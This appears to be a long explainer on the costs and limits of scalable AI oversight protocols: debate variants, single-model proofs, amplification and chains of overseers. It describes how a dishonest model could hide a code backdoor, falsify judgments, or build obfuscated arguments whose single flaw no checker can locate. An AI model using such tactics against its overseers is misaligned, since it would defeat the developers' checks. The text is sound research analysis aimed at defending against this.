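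The next step of the debate depends on a definite answer, so Alice and Bob draw one at random, using the probability Alice predicted. Each contributes a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's, and they add the two and drop the whole part of the sum. The result is random as long as one of them is honest. If Bob thinks the prediction is wrong, Bob can stop the debate. The judge then puts that one question to many people and compares the share who say yes with Alice's prediction. If Bob never stops the debate, its final answer stands and the judge doesn't have to ask anyone.

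A poll can't detect very small errors, and a dishonest Alice could make a small error at every step. The damage depends on how sensitive the procedure is to such errors. A procedure M is K-Lipschitz at an oracle O if, for every other oracle O′ and every input x,

|P[M says yes with O] − P[M says yes with O′]| < K × δ,

where δ is the largest difference between the two oracles' probabilities of answering yes to any question. If K is 2, shifting all the probabilities by up to one percentage point changes the chance of a final yes by less than two points.

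The 2024 conference version of *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* compares two ways of combining answers from a population. The average barely changes if a few answers change, but the XOR, which is 1 if an odd number of people say yes and 0 otherwise, flips if a single answer changes. For a procedure like the XOR, K can be as large as T. For a majority vote among T people, K stays at around 5 however many vote if 70% of people lean one way, but grows as √T if opinion is almost evenly split.

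The code-review procedure is also sensitive, because it rejects the change if any answer is no. Suppose people almost never reject a safe line. Adding a one-in-a-million chance of a mistaken no on each of a million lines lowers the chance of approving a safe change from nearly 100% to about 37%. K is therefore around a million for this procedure.

The number of samples the judge needs is proportional to K², because a larger K requires a more precise poll, and halving a poll's margin of error takes four times as many people. Once K reaches √T, K² equals T, and the debate no longer needs fewer human judgments than carrying out the whole procedure with real people. For a procedure with a million steps, this happens at K = 1,000, even ignoring the constant factor.

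### The constant in the noisy protocol

That constant factor is very large as published. The protocol sets d to 150K, rounded up, and the judge draws

r = 192 × d² × log 100

samples, where log is the natural logarithm. At K = 1, d is 150 and r is 192 × 22,500 × 4.605, or about 19.9 million. If each answer took one minute, settling one disputed step would take about 330,000 hours, which is more than 160 years of full-time work. A procedure with fewer than 20 million human judgments would be cheaper to carry out directly. The review of a million-line change, at one judgment per line, is well below that size.

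The 2024 version gives the same two formulas. It also refers to a proof of the noisy result in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. The constants in that proof are different, and according to the paper, readers who are unsure should trust the Lean ones. The project's documentation, *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, describes a result of the same form, but for a version of the protocol that counts only oracle queries as taking time. The Lean proof therefore confirms that the method works, but not the figure of 20 million.

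Most of the 20 million samples are needed only because the proof is loose. The judge's estimate has to be within 1/(8d) of the true probability at least 98% of the time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues guarantee this with a version of the Chernoff bound, a standard limit on how far a sample average is likely to stray from the true average. Hoeffding's inequality, which is equally standard, gives the same guarantee with 32 × d² × log 100 samples, or about 3.3 million, a sixth as many.

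The choice of d = 150K is also very cautious. It limits the total effect of small errors on the result to 1/150, so the honest debater wins at least 60% of the time. In *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, an online discussion of the Lean proof, Irving (2023) explains that these probabilities only need to be above one half. With d = 15K, the same argument still gives the honest debater at least a 54% chance of winning, and the number of samples at K = 1 falls to about 33,000, which is 600 times fewer than the published number.

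A 54% chance is only slightly better than even, so a developer who wanted near-certainty would have to repeat the debate many times. But much of the doubt comes from assuming that the procedure itself may be right only two thirds of the time. If the procedure were almost always right, the honest debater would win about 87% of single debates with the smaller d.

The factor of K² is harder to remove, because it comes from polling itself. To distinguish two probabilities that differ by a small amount e, a poll needs a number of people proportional to 1/e², and e has to shrink as K grows.

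Where people mostly agree, the judge can avoid this calculation. Suppose at least 90% of reviewers would give the same answer about each line of code. The debaters can then treat the majority view as the correct answer and use the protocol without noise. If five randomly chosen reviewers judge the disputed line, there is about a 99% chance that most of them will give the majority view. The protocol therefore needs only five human judgments, however long the code is. The judge needs the large polls only if the result depends on questions that divide people, or on the exact proportion who would say yes.

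### Proofs from a single model

Debate requires two models of similar ability, one of which must be honest. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) argue that these assumptions may be unrealistic and ask whether one untrusted model could prove its answer to the judge without an opponent.

For purely mechanical computations, a single model can often convince a judge that its answer is correct. *Towards a Doubly Efficient IP = PSPACE* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026) proves that this is possible for every PSPACE problem that a computer can solve in n^O(log n) steps. The judge's time is polynomial in n, although the computation may take much longer. Classical proofs of this kind turn a computation into equations and test them at random points. This requires knowing how each step works, so it doesn't work for a step that consists of asking a person.

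Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024) prove in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* that no general method can avoid the problem. Such a method would have to work for every black box, including a random oracle, whose answers are random but fixed. They show that computations which consult a random oracle have no short proofs that are quick to check. This remains true if the judge can question the model, and even if a cheating model has limited computing power.

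Chen and colleagues explain the result with a computation whose output depends on every answer being correct, such as the XOR of a million answers. A dishonest model can flip the output by changing one answer. If the judge checks 1,000 answers at random, the chance of finding the false one is 0.1%, and nothing in the other answers indicates where it is. In a debate without noise, Bob would point to it and the judge would need one query.

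A single model can still prove its answer if the computation is ε-robust, meaning that its output stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the answers to its questions are changed. To make the judge accept a wrong result, a dishonest model must then falsify more than a fraction ε of the answers, which random checks can detect. The number of checks needed doesn't depend on the total number of answers. If ε is 1%, 459 checks give a 99% chance of finding a false answer.

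The judge must also prevent the model from changing its answers after learning which ones will be checked. In the most efficient protocol for robust computations, the model first commits to its complete list of questions and answers by sending a cryptographic fingerprint of it. The model then gives a short cryptographic proof that the final result follows from the list. Finally, the judge chooses entries at random, the model reveals them, and the judge asks people those questions to see whether their answers match the model's.

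The table gives the costs of the four protocols. Q is the number of human judgments in the full computation, D is the length of its longest chain of dependent steps, and n is the length of the input. In protocols where the cheating model has unlimited computing power, the chance of accepting a false claim is at most 2^−σ. Õ is O without logarithmic factors. The bounds also leave out the length of each question.

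| What the judge can assume | Cheating model's computing power | Human-judgment queries | Judge's computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε-robust, no question depends on an earlier answer | Unlimited | O(σ/ε) | Õ(σ(εQD + 1/ε + n)) |
| ε-robust, questions depend on earlier answers through h levels | Unlimited | Õ(σh/ε) | Õ(σh(εQD + 1/ε + n)) |
| ε-robust, questions may depend on earlier answers | Polynomial | O(1/ε) | Õ(1/ε + n) |
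| Oracle is a low-degree polynomial | Polynomial | 1 | Õ(n) |

Protecting against a model with unlimited computing power saves human queries but can take a lot of computing. With ε fixed at 1%, the term εQD grows in proportion to the number of judgments in the full computation. The third protocol removes that term by relying on cryptography, which a model with enough computing power could break.

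Robustness is a demanding condition for safety checks. Chen and colleagues consider it natural because human judgments contain errors, and a result that depends on every judgment being right wouldn't mean much. They suggest making tasks robust through redundancy, for instance by asking several people and taking the majority answer. This helps with accidental errors, but not with a model that chooses which answers to falsify. In the code-review procedure, one false answer can hide a backdoor, so ε is below one in a million. If five people judge each line, the model has to falsify three answers out of five million, an even smaller fraction, so the judge would still have to check almost everything.

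A single-model proof is better suited to questions about the work as a whole, such as whether most of the code is well documented. Debate is much better for exposing a single hidden flaw, provided Bob can find it and has a reason to report it.

The protocol in the last row needs only one query because two different polynomials of low degree can agree at only a small fraction of points. If the model commits to a polynomial that encodes a false answer, a check at one random point will probably show that it differs from the correct one. Chen and colleagues suggest using the protocol for databases, which a standard construction can turn into low-degree polynomials. But the value at a random point depends on the whole database, so somebody has to compute it or make it available. Nobody has shown that human judgment has this structure, and it isn't clear what it would mean to ask a person for the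 value at a random point. Chen and colleagues present the protocol as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine-learning model could learn.

### What the transcript leaves out

All the protocols that need only a few human queries assume that the work can be written out as steps that people could judge. The 2023 theorems apply to computations that a person could have verified by reading the entire transcript, given enough time. A model may reach a conclusion without such a transcript. It might recognise that a piece of code is dangerous from patterns in millions of training examples, and a step-by-step explanation that a person could check might have to cover much of that evidence. Breaking the argument into smaller claims can avoid writing everything out, but it lets a dishonest debater hide an error where neither side can find it.

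People must also be able to judge each step correctly. The noisy protocol allows for disagreement, but it compares Alice's prediction with people's answers, which may be wrong. If 95% of reviewers would miss a subtle backdoor in a line of code, Alice can correctly predict that 95% of them will call the line safe, and Bob has no winning objection. Asking more people would not correct the mistake. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debate can work when the oracle is wrong about some questions.

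The bounds are in terms of T, the length of the procedure, and don't mention the overseen model's parameter count N. For a transcript of fixed length, a larger model doesn't need more human queries. The computing cost does rise with N if the debaters are as large as the overseen model. Since processing a token takes about 2N operations, two debaters that each process a transcript of T tokens use about 4NT operations, while writing an answer of A tokens takes about 2NA. The oversight share is then

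4NT / 2NA = 2T / A.

The cost exponent is 1, so the share is the same for every model size, but it can be very high. If Alice needs a billion tokens to justify a change of 10 million tokens, the debate takes 200 times as much compute as writing the change. That would be much more practical in training than for every action in deployment.

Larger models may also take on work that needs longer transcripts. If the transcript length T grows as N^b for answers of the same length, the compute needed for debate grows roughly as N^(1 + b), and the oversight share grows as N^b. With b = 0.5, a model 10,000 times larger would need a transcript 100 times longer, and the oversight share would also be 100 times larger. In the protocol without noise, the judge would still ask a human only one question per debate, but would need about seven more bits to locate the disputed step. The theorems don't determine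 b, which depends on what developers ask larger models to do and how much explanation people need.

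## What does oversight cost when an argument must be broken down step by step?

In doubly-efficient debate, the transcript that Alice must write may be too long for any model to produce. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explains that each shortcut a model learned in training may take a long chain of simple steps to justify to a person. If an answer uses 1,000 shortcuts and each takes 1,000 steps to justify, the full argument has a million steps.

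In a recursive debate, Alice writes out only the parts in dispute. Alice lists the 1,000 shortcuts, Bob disputes one, and Alice expands it into 1,000 steps. Bob then disputes one of those steps, and a person judges it. Alice has written 2,000 steps. With d levels of expansion, Alice writes 1,000 × d steps, whereas the full argument has 1,000^d.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) describes how a step-by-step argument could work for a pull request. The reviewing model says that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The coding model traces through the function, and the reviewer disputes one step, which calls a library. The coding model cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the production system runs a different version. A person can check the version quickly without understanding the rest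 of the code.

All of this depends on Bob disputing the right step at every level.

### Obfuscated arguments

Suppose x is the product of two large primes. A fast test can show that x isn't prime without finding its factors. Finding them is much harder, which is what RSA encryption relies on for its security. A dishonest Alice claims that x is prime, splits the numbers from 2 to √x into intervals, and says that none of them contains a factor. Both debaters can run the test, so both know that one interval contains a factor, but Bob can't tell which one without factoring x. If x has 2,048 bits, Alice halves the range each time, and Bob guesses which half contains the factor, his chance of reaching it is about 1 in 2^1,024.

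In the obfuscated arguments problem, a dishonest debater splits an easy question into sub-claims so that at least one is false, but neither side can feasibly find out which. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports this problem in debates between people about physics. The judges had passed a test of critical reasoning but got at least one easy physics question wrong. Barnes and Christiano found rules that dealt with other dishonest tactics, such as evasion and ambiguous wording, but not with this one. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they studied. In their examples, finding the flaw seemed to require looking at every claim.

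Barnes and Christiano describe how to construct such arguments. To defend a false claim F, Alice picks a statement A that is about 50% likely to be true, then asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these assertions is false (the second if A is true, the first if A is false), and a debater who doesn't know whether A is true can't tell which. Alice can then defend each assertion in the same way. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, exactly one of them false, and checking one at random finds it about 0.1% of the time. To be sure of finding it, Bob has to check them all, so recursion doesn't reduce his work as intended.

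The judge can't simply disqualify arguments like this, because honest ones can look the same. Barnes and Christiano expanded less than half of each of two honest arguments and already had around 30 claims in each. The debaters' estimates for the individual claims at the ends of the branches differed by at most about four percentage points, so the judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side. In both the honest and the dishonest case, the judge sees a long argument that one debater says probably contains no flaw and the other says probably does.

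They conclude that people can trust an argument only if a random search would find a flaw in it if its conclusion were wrong. That is possible if the argument is short, or if it would take many flaws to make the conclusion wrong.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues responded with a protocol in which Bob, the estimator, doesn't have to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, gives an answer, and Bob gives a probability that the correct answer is yes. Alice and Bob then repeat three steps.

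1. Alice splits the current claim into q sub-claims.
2. Bob estimates the probability that each sub-claim is true.
3. Alice picks one sub-claim for the next round and says whether Bob's estimate for it is too high, too low or about right.

In the last round, a person judges the remaining claim. In earlier rounds, the protocol compares Bob's estimates for the sub-claims with his estimate for the claim they came from. Alice gains if the two are inconsistent in the direction she predicted, and loses if they are inconsistent in the other direction. The stakes rise with each round, so that Alice can make up for earlier losses by catching Bob late.

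Suppose Alice splits a false claim into 100 sub-claims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob says that each has a 99% chance of being true. Alice can pick any of them, but she can't tell whether 99% is too high or too low for that one. If she obfuscates again at the next level, the chance that she has picked the false branch drops to 1 in 10,000. Bob therefore doesn't need to know more than Alice does, as long as he gives probabilities that she can't tell are too high or too low.

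For this reason an honest Bob needs only an effort comparable to Alice's. The proof builds Bob's strategy out of calls to Alice's own, and the number of calls doesn't depend on how hard the sub-claims are to solve. In the corrected version of July 2026, it is of the order

q × 2^(3q) × n × d² / η²

where n is the length of the question, d the number of levels and η the margin of error in Alice's reward. "Comparable" holds only while q is small. The factor 2^(3q) is about 33,000 for five sub-claims and about a billion for ten.

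The proof also shows only that such a strategy exists. It constructs the strategy by repeatedly correcting Bob's estimates against the true answers, which nobody has for the questions that matter, so a developer would have to rely on training to find something similar. In the one attempt to train the protocol from end to end, it did not. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained small Llama models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on questions about long passages of text. In the 1-billion-parameter run, the estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60%, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. The larger models did little better. The provers often produced sub-claims that had little to do with the original claim. Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the theory's incentives and the way models learn, not merely to the size of the models. Their experiments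 can't separate the two explanations, because training can't reward sensible ways of splitting a claim if the model can't produce them. They also didn't test obfuscated arguments directly.

The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, so Bob may lose on a particular one, and it requires Bob to know roughly what Alice knows. Irving says in the discussion below *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a post summarising the protocol, that the result would not hold if Alice were a much stronger or very different model. A developer therefore can't save money by giving Bob's role to a much smaller model, and the compute needed for a debate of fixed shape rises at least in proportion to N, the size of the overseen model.

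### Stability and the corrected error

Honest provers must also be able to win, and for some arguments they can't. Suppose a claim is true because all 100 of its sub-claims are true. Bob, a dishonest prover, says the claim is certainly false because exactly one sub-claim is false, but he claims not to know which. He therefore gives each sub-claim a 99% chance of being true. He is completely wrong about the main claim but only one percentage point off on each sub-claim. If this happens at three levels in a row, the error that reaches the human judge is one in a million.

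Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require stability. A decomposition is ρ-stable if an error of at most ε in the estimate for each sub-claim causes an error of at most ρ × ε in the main claim. In the example, ρ is 100. The protocol needs stability to be useful, because Alice may be unable to win with an honest argument that is unstable. It remains safe without stability, because a dishonest Alice still gains nothing on average.

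The 2025 version handled probabilities incorrectly. It used Bob's estimates to draw a random true-or-false outcome for each sub-claim in turn, and each new estimate was conditional on the outcomes already drawn. Alice could then challenge one of these conditional estimates. Suppose that exactly one of two sub-claims is false and nobody knows which. Bob gives the first a 50% chance of being true. If the draw comes out "true", Bob has to give the second a 0% chance. But the draw was random, so the second sub-claim still has a 50% chance of being true. Alice can object that Bob's 0% is too low and profit from it without knowing which sub-claim is false.

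The corrected version uses marginal probabilities, meaning the overall chance that each sub-claim is true. In the example, that chance is 50% for both sub-claims, so Alice has nothing to exploit.

The correction also increased the number of debates the protocol requires. The original theorem assumed that errors would halve from each level to the next (ρ = 1/2), on the grounds that votes over enough independent evidence could achieve this. With marginal probabilities, Bob can correlate the errors. If Bob says there is a 10% chance that all the sub-claims are false at once, each estimate is off by ten points, and so is the estimate for a main claim that rests on them. Errors are therefore not guaranteed to shrink, so ρ is at least 1. A developer must now run on the order of ρ^d debates to get a useful training signal, compared with q^d if Bob disputes sub-claims at random.

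### Fractional block sensitivity

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) uses the same ρ in a simpler protocol with a stronger guarantee. Its running example is a model that does social science research. Alice claims that a statistical assumption is justified, and everyone agrees to accept her claim if most published papers on the subject are correct and support it. Each paper is one sub-claim.

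Suppose Alice says that two thirds of the papers support the assumption. If the assumption in fact lacks majority support, at least a sixth of all the papers must be ones that Alice has falsely listed as supporting it. Bob picks a paper at random from Alice's two thirds, and the chance that it is one of the false ones is at least

(1/6) / (2/3) = 1/4.

But if Alice says that 50 out of 99 papers support the assumption, one false claim about a paper is enough to overturn the majority. If Bob checks one of the 50 at random, he has only a 2% chance of finding the false claim, and he has to check all 50 to be sure.

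Fractional block sensitivity extends this idea to any rule for combining sub-claims. A block is a set of sub-claims whose answers, if all of them were reversed, would overturn the conclusion. Give every block B a weight w_B of zero or more, so that for each sub-claim, the weights of all the blocks containing it add up to at most 1. Then ρ is the largest possible total weight:

ρ = max Σ w_B.

Bob can use a second calculation to choose what to check. It assigns each sub-claim i a weight t_i of zero or more, keeping the total weight as small as possible while the weights in every block add up to at least 1. This smallest total is also ρ, and Bob picks sub-claim i with probability t_i / ρ. If Alice's conclusion is wrong, the false answers must form a block, so their weights add up to at least 1 and Bob picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ.

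The table shows the values for 99 sub-claims.

| Rule for accepting the claim | Sub-claims Alice says are true | ρ | Minimum chance that one pick exposes a lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 99 | 2.0 | 51% |
| Majority | 66 | 3.9 | 26% |
| Majority | 55 | 9.2 | 11% |
| Majority | 50 | 50 | 2% |
| All must be true | 99 | 99 | 1% |

The rule and the evidence both matter. For example, a majority vote can be as safe as the first row or nearly as fragile as the last, depending on how large a majority Alice claims.

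### From one pick to a whole debate

In the protocol of Li and colleagues, the debaters agree on a limit for ρ in advance. At each level, Alice splits the current claim and says which sub-claims are true. Bob calculates the sensitivity, and if it exceeds the limit, Alice loses at once. Otherwise, Bob picks a sub-claim at random with the probabilities above, and the debate continues with it. After d levels, a person judges the final claim, and Alice wins if the person's answer matches hers.

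If Alice's original answer is wrong, Bob's pick lands on another wrong answer with a probability of at least 1/ρ at each level. The chance of following the lie all the way to the human judge is therefore at least

(1/ρ)^d = ρ^(−d).

That may be very small, so the debaters repeat the debate. The chance that m separate runs all miss the lie is at most (1 − ρ^(−d))^m, which is roughly e^(−m / ρ^d). To bring this down to 1/n, where n is the length of the question, takes about

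m = ρ^d × log n

runs, with log the natural logarithm. A full search of the argument would have to examine q^d final claims.

With q = 99 sub-claims per split, ρ = 4 and d = 5 levels, ρ^d is 1,024 and q^d is about 9.5 billion. A single run has at least a 1 in 1,024 chance of exposing a lie. About 4,700 runs are enough for a 99% chance of exposing it, and about 14,000 reduce the chance of missing it to one in a million.

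If the full argument has L = q^d final claims, then ρ^d = L^(log ρ / log q). For ρ = 4 and q = 99, the exponent is about 0.3, so an argument a million times longer needs about 65 times as many runs, apart from the log n factor.

Longer questions may need more levels. Li and colleagues take d to grow as log n, as is standard in this theory. If d = log₂ n, then

ρ^d = n^(log₂ ρ),

which is n² for ρ = 4. The total number of runs grows as n² × log n, while the full search grows as about n^6.6. Both are polynomial, but for n = 1,000 the first is about 7 million and the second about 8 × 10^19. Seven million is feasible for machines, but would be a lot of human judgments for a single question.

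### Who does the work?

The human judge answers one question in every run that reaches the last level. In the five-level example, 99% confidence therefore takes up to 4,700 human judgments. Doubly-efficient debate would need only one judgment, but Alice would have to write out the full argument, including all 9.5 billion final claims.

Alice does most of the machine work. At each level, Alice finds a suitable split and answers all the sub-claims, which comes to 5 × 99 = 495 answers per run and about 2.3 million over 4,700 runs. Bob only calculates how the conclusion depends on the sub-claims, without having to know whether any of them is true. This calculation is easy for a majority vote. It could be much harder for an arbitrary rule, since 99 sub-claims can form an enormous number of blocks, but the protocol assumes that everyone has agreed on a simple rule beforehand.

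This is a large improvement on prover-estimator debate, where Bob's effort grows exponentially with q. The guarantee is also stronger, because it holds for each question rather than only on average. Bob's best strategy no longer depends on what Alice does, which should make training easier.

The proof assumes that people don't make mistakes, but they do. In the example, a lie may cause Alice to lose only 0.1% of runs. If people misjudge 1% of the final claims, an honest Alice would lose about 47 of 4,700 runs, ten times as many as the lie would cause. The judge could ask several more people whenever the first answer goes against Alice. This would add little work, since it would happen in about one run in a hundred, but it works only if people's mistakes are independent.

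The number of human judgments depends on ρ and d, not directly on N. But suppose that each time N increases tenfold, developers give the model tasks that need one more level of decomposition. With ρ = 4, the number of runs then rises fourfold each time, or as N^0.6. The compute Alice uses per answer also rises in proportion to N, so the compute for the debates grows as about N^1.6. If the checked answers stay the same length, the oversight share grows as N^0.6. If the tasks don't need more levels of decomposition, the number of human judgments and the oversight share both stay constant.

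### Why no protocol can do much better

Li and colleagues also prove a lower bound. Suppose that every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ, and that Bob and the judge together may make m queries about human judgments. Sensitivities multiply from level to level, so the sensitivity of the whole argument is at least ρ^d. It follows that, however Bob and the judge choose their queries, there is some block of final claims that they have at most an m / ρ^d chance of touching. Now imagine a world in which people would give the opposite answers to exactly those claims. The correct conclusion is different there, but Bob and the judge will usually see the same answers as before and reach the same verdict. To be right with a probability of at least 1 − ε in both worlds, they need

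m ≥ (1 − 2ε) × ρ^d.

For 95% reliability with ρ^d = 1,024, this is 922 queries. The protocol matches the bound up to a constant factor and needs the extra log n only for near-certainty.

This lower bound applies to each question separately. Many lower bounds in computer science apply only to the hardest case of a problem, so a developer can hope that real cases are easier. Here, if the best decomposition of a question has a sensitivity of ρ at each of d levels, that question needs on the order of ρ^d queries. The proof assumes that the final claims are all different questions, because one answer would settle them all if they were the same.

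The bound counts Bob's queries as well as the judge's, so it is compatible with doubly-efficient debate, where Bob does nearly all the checking. Bob might be able to do the same here by running thousands of trial debates against copies of Alice, predicting the human verdict each time, and calling in a person only for a final claim that looked false. That would move nearly all the queries from people to machines without changing the total, provided Bob can predict human judgments accurately.

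Reducing the total would require knowing more about human judgment than its answers. The proof treats human judgment as a black box, in which the answers to some questions reveal nothing about the answers to others, so the proof can reverse the answers in one block and leave everything else unchanged. Knowing completely how human judgment works would require something like reading the code that implements it, which Li and colleagues consider implausible. A weaker assumption might be enough, such as that people's answers to related questions follow some known pattern, as in the single-model proofs that need only one query.

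### Can developers do without fragile arguments?

One response to these limits is that people shouldn't trust fragile arguments anyway. Li and colleagues say one should be very suspicious of an argument that relies on fuzzy human judgments and would fail if one of them changed. Scientists who combine many studies routinely drop one at a time to check whether the conclusion still holds. Mathematical proofs are an exception, because they are fragile in this sense and still trustworthy. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could write Lean proofs of mathematical sub-claims and use debate for the rest.

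This is persuasive when there is plenty of evidence for a conclusion and no single piece is essential. It is much less persuasive for code review, where the question itself makes the argument fragile. A million-line change is free of backdoors only if every line is. Splitting the claim into a million sub-claims at once gives ρ = 1,000,000. Splitting it in half 20 times gives ρ = 2 at each level, but multiplying across the levels gives 2^20, which is again about a million. No other way of dividing up the lines would help, because one bad line is always enough to make the answer wrong. A rule against fragile arguments would therefore prevent an honest Alice from showing that a clean change is clean, as well as preventing a dishonest Alice from getting a backdoor past the judge.

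Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that Alice could instead supply many tests, so that the case for the code doesn't depend on any one of them. This may work well for ordinary bugs, but the tests have to be independent, and the protocol doesn't check that they are. If a backdoor opens only when someone enters a secret phrase, all the tests can pass and be misleading for the same reason.

Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions can't be justified by arguments that are short or robust enough. In a comment on the Brown-Cohen and Irving post, Barnes praises the theory but says that prover-estimator debate doesn't solve the examples that originally showed the problem, because it excludes arguments in which every step must be right. Barnes would like a protocol that can determine whether the debaters could find a flaw if one existed. For example, mathematicians who understand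 a proof that a number is composite can quickly see whether one of its lemmas is wrong, but they have no such insight into which interval contains a factor. A protocol that could distinguish these cases could safely accept some long, fragile arguments.

Nobody knows how many of the questions that developers care about have robust arguments. Barnes concedes that the honest debaters in the physics experiments may have used the wrong tactics and might have done better with more independent lines of evidence. Jacob Pfau, another participant in the discussion, proposes measuring this with questions such as whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another. Only the debaters would be able to see the proof. They would have to argue from what makes a proof natural or clear, and Pfau isn't sure what independent evidence would look like there.

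## Does a chain of overseers stay affordable and reliable?

Debaters have to repeat a recursive debate from the start for every new question. A developer could avoid this by training a model on the answers that a person and several AI helpers reach together. The trained model then answers such questions alone, and copies of it help the person with harder ones. Repeating this process creates a chain in which each trusted model oversees a stronger one. Researchers call this nested oversight.

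### Replacing a tree of helpers with a trained model

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed a method of this kind called iterated amplification. A person splits a question into subquestions, gives each to a copy of the current model, and combines the answers. The model then learns to predict the combined answer directly. At first the model's answers are random, so the person can answer only questions that need no help. Once the model has learned those, the person can use it to answer slightly harder ones, which the model then learns too.

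One of their examples is a person comparing two designs for a public transit system. The person might ask which design is more useful, which costs more and what could go wrong with each. The cost question splits further into construction, maintenance and disruption to the city.

Suppose every question splits into five subquestions, ten levels deep. Without any training, a single question would need 5^10, or about 9.8 million, answers at the lowest level alone. The number grows exponentially with depth, as it does in a full search of a recursive debate.

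With training, each level needs only one round. If a round uses 100,000 questions with five subanswers each, ten rounds use five million subanswers, about half as many as the single question above needs. After that, the model answers each new question directly. The total work grows linearly with the number of levels, as long as harder levels don't need many more training questions or a much larger model. Christiano and colleagues hope that the final model will approximate "an exponentially large team" of copies of the person. They trained one model continuously instead of running a separate round for each level, and made the questions harder whenever it predicted its training answers with 85% accuracy.

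Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five algorithmic tasks, such as finding the shortest path through a network of 64 points. A hand-written program took the person's place, and a second model learned to imitate how the program split questions and combined answers, so training consulted the program only 6,000 to 24,000 times per task. Ordinary supervised learning needed tens of millions of correct answers. At a minute per query, a person would need 100 to 400 hours to do the program's part, whereas providing even ten million answers would take about 170,000 hours. The method roughly doubled the compute per question. But a program splits questions far more predictably than a person does, and the researchers expect realistic tasks to need many more queries.

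The saving comes with a risk of compounding errors, because the model at each level learns from answers that may contain the previous level's mistakes. If a combined answer is right only when all five subanswers are, and each subanswer is right 99% of the time, the combined answer is right 95% of the time. If the model copies these answers perfectly and the process repeats, accuracy falls to 78% at the next level and 28% at the one after.

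The loss was much smaller in the experiments. In one task, the model had to work out where an item ends up after up to 63 repetitions of the same shuffle. At each level, the combined answers were only slightly less accurate than the model's own answers at the level below. Each question splits into two main subquestions, over about five levels, and accuracy on the simplest questions soon approached 100%. Errors can still double at each level. If they do, keeping them to 1% after five levels requires an error rate of at most about 0.03% on the simplest questions.

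*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a variant in which the person and the helpers also inspect the model during training. This could catch mistakes before the next level builds on them, but every inspection takes extra model calls and perhaps more human time.

### Helpers that judge the work

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) applies the same idea to judging work, in a method called recursive reward modelling. People give feedback on a first agent's work, and a reward model learns from that feedback to score the agent during training. The trained agent then helps people judge a second agent's work, the second helps with a third's, and so on.

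For example, a person training a model to write novels would have to read each novel to judge it. Helpers could instead summarise the plot, check the grammar, describe how the characters develop and assess the flow of the prose. At 250 words a minute, a 100,000-word novel takes nearly seven hours to read, while 2,000 words of notes from the helpers take eight minutes.

People do a smaller share of the judging at each level, but somebody has to train the helpers. If each task needed four separately trained helpers, and each helper's task needed four more, three levels would require 4 + 16 + 64 = 84 extra training runs. Leike and colleagues suggest that the agents could share parameters or even be copies of one agent, which would avoid most of those runs.

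The method depends on judging being easier than doing the work, and on each helper's task being simpler and narrower than that of the agent it helps to judge. The helpers must also cover everything that matters. If none of them checks whether a novel is original, the writing model may learn to copy existing books. Leike and colleagues propose that one agent could suggest how to divide the judging while another looks for omissions. They leave open whether mistakes grow from one agent to the next, and whether something like a group of independently trained helpers could reduce them.

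### The compute of a chain

Leike and colleagues compare their method to a company in which managers judge only the people who report to them. If every manager has ten direct reports, 1,000 workers need 100 managers, ten senior managers and one chief executive, a total of 111 overseers.

The same arithmetic applies to a chain of models in which each overseer is a tenth the size of the model above it. Compute per token is roughly proportional to size, so if every overseer processes as many tokens as the top model, their combined cost relative to the top model's is

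1/10 + 1/100 + 1/1,000 + … = 1/9,

or about 11%. If each overseer is 1/r the size of the next model, the total approaches 1 / (r − 1). With r = 2, the overseers together cost about as much as the top model.

For a fixed r, the oversight share is therefore about the same for every size N of the top model, and the cost exponent is 1. The number of links grows only with the logarithm of N. If people directly oversee only the smallest model, their hours don't have to grow with N.

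The actual share depends on how the chain works. If the developer trusts each overseer after training, only the one directly below the top model has to run in deployment, and the share in a tenfold chain is 10%. If every overseer has to read the record three times, the share triples. Training the overseers takes a smaller share of compute, because training compute grows roughly as N^1.8. It adds about 1.6% to the compute needed to train the top model in a tenfold chain, and about 40% in a twofold chain. A developer may also already have suitable smaller models from earlier generations.

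### Longer chains have more ways to fail

A chain of overseers works only if every link does. If each of L links succeeds independently with probability p, the whole chain succeeds with probability p^L. A chain of five links that each succeed 90% of the time succeeds about 59% of the time.

The table shows chains that start with an overseer of 1 billion parameters and end with a model of 1 trillion.

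| Links | Size ratio per link | Compute of all overseers, relative to the top model | Chain's success if each link succeeds 90% of the time | Success per link needed for 90% overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 90% | 90% |
| 3 | 10 | 11% | 73% | 96.5% |
| 5 | 4 | 34% | 59% | 97.9% |
| 10 | 2 | 100% | 35% | 99.0% |
| 30 | 1.26 | 386% | 4% | 99.6% |

A longer chain of overseers uses more compute and can fail in more places. Adding links is worthwhile only if overseeing a slightly stronger model is much easier than overseeing a far stronger one.

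A developer can also use more compute to make each link more reliable. If an overseer is right 90% of the time, the majority of five independent judgments is right 99.1% of the time. Five such links all succeed 96% of the time, but the overseers then use 168% as much compute as the top model, up from 34%. But copies of the same model may all miss the same flaw, and then the extra judgments don't help.

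Failures at different links may not be independent either. If each of five links succeeds 90% of the time, the chain's success rate can range from 50%, if no two links ever fail together, to 90%, if all five always fail together.

### Measuring oversight with Elo ratings

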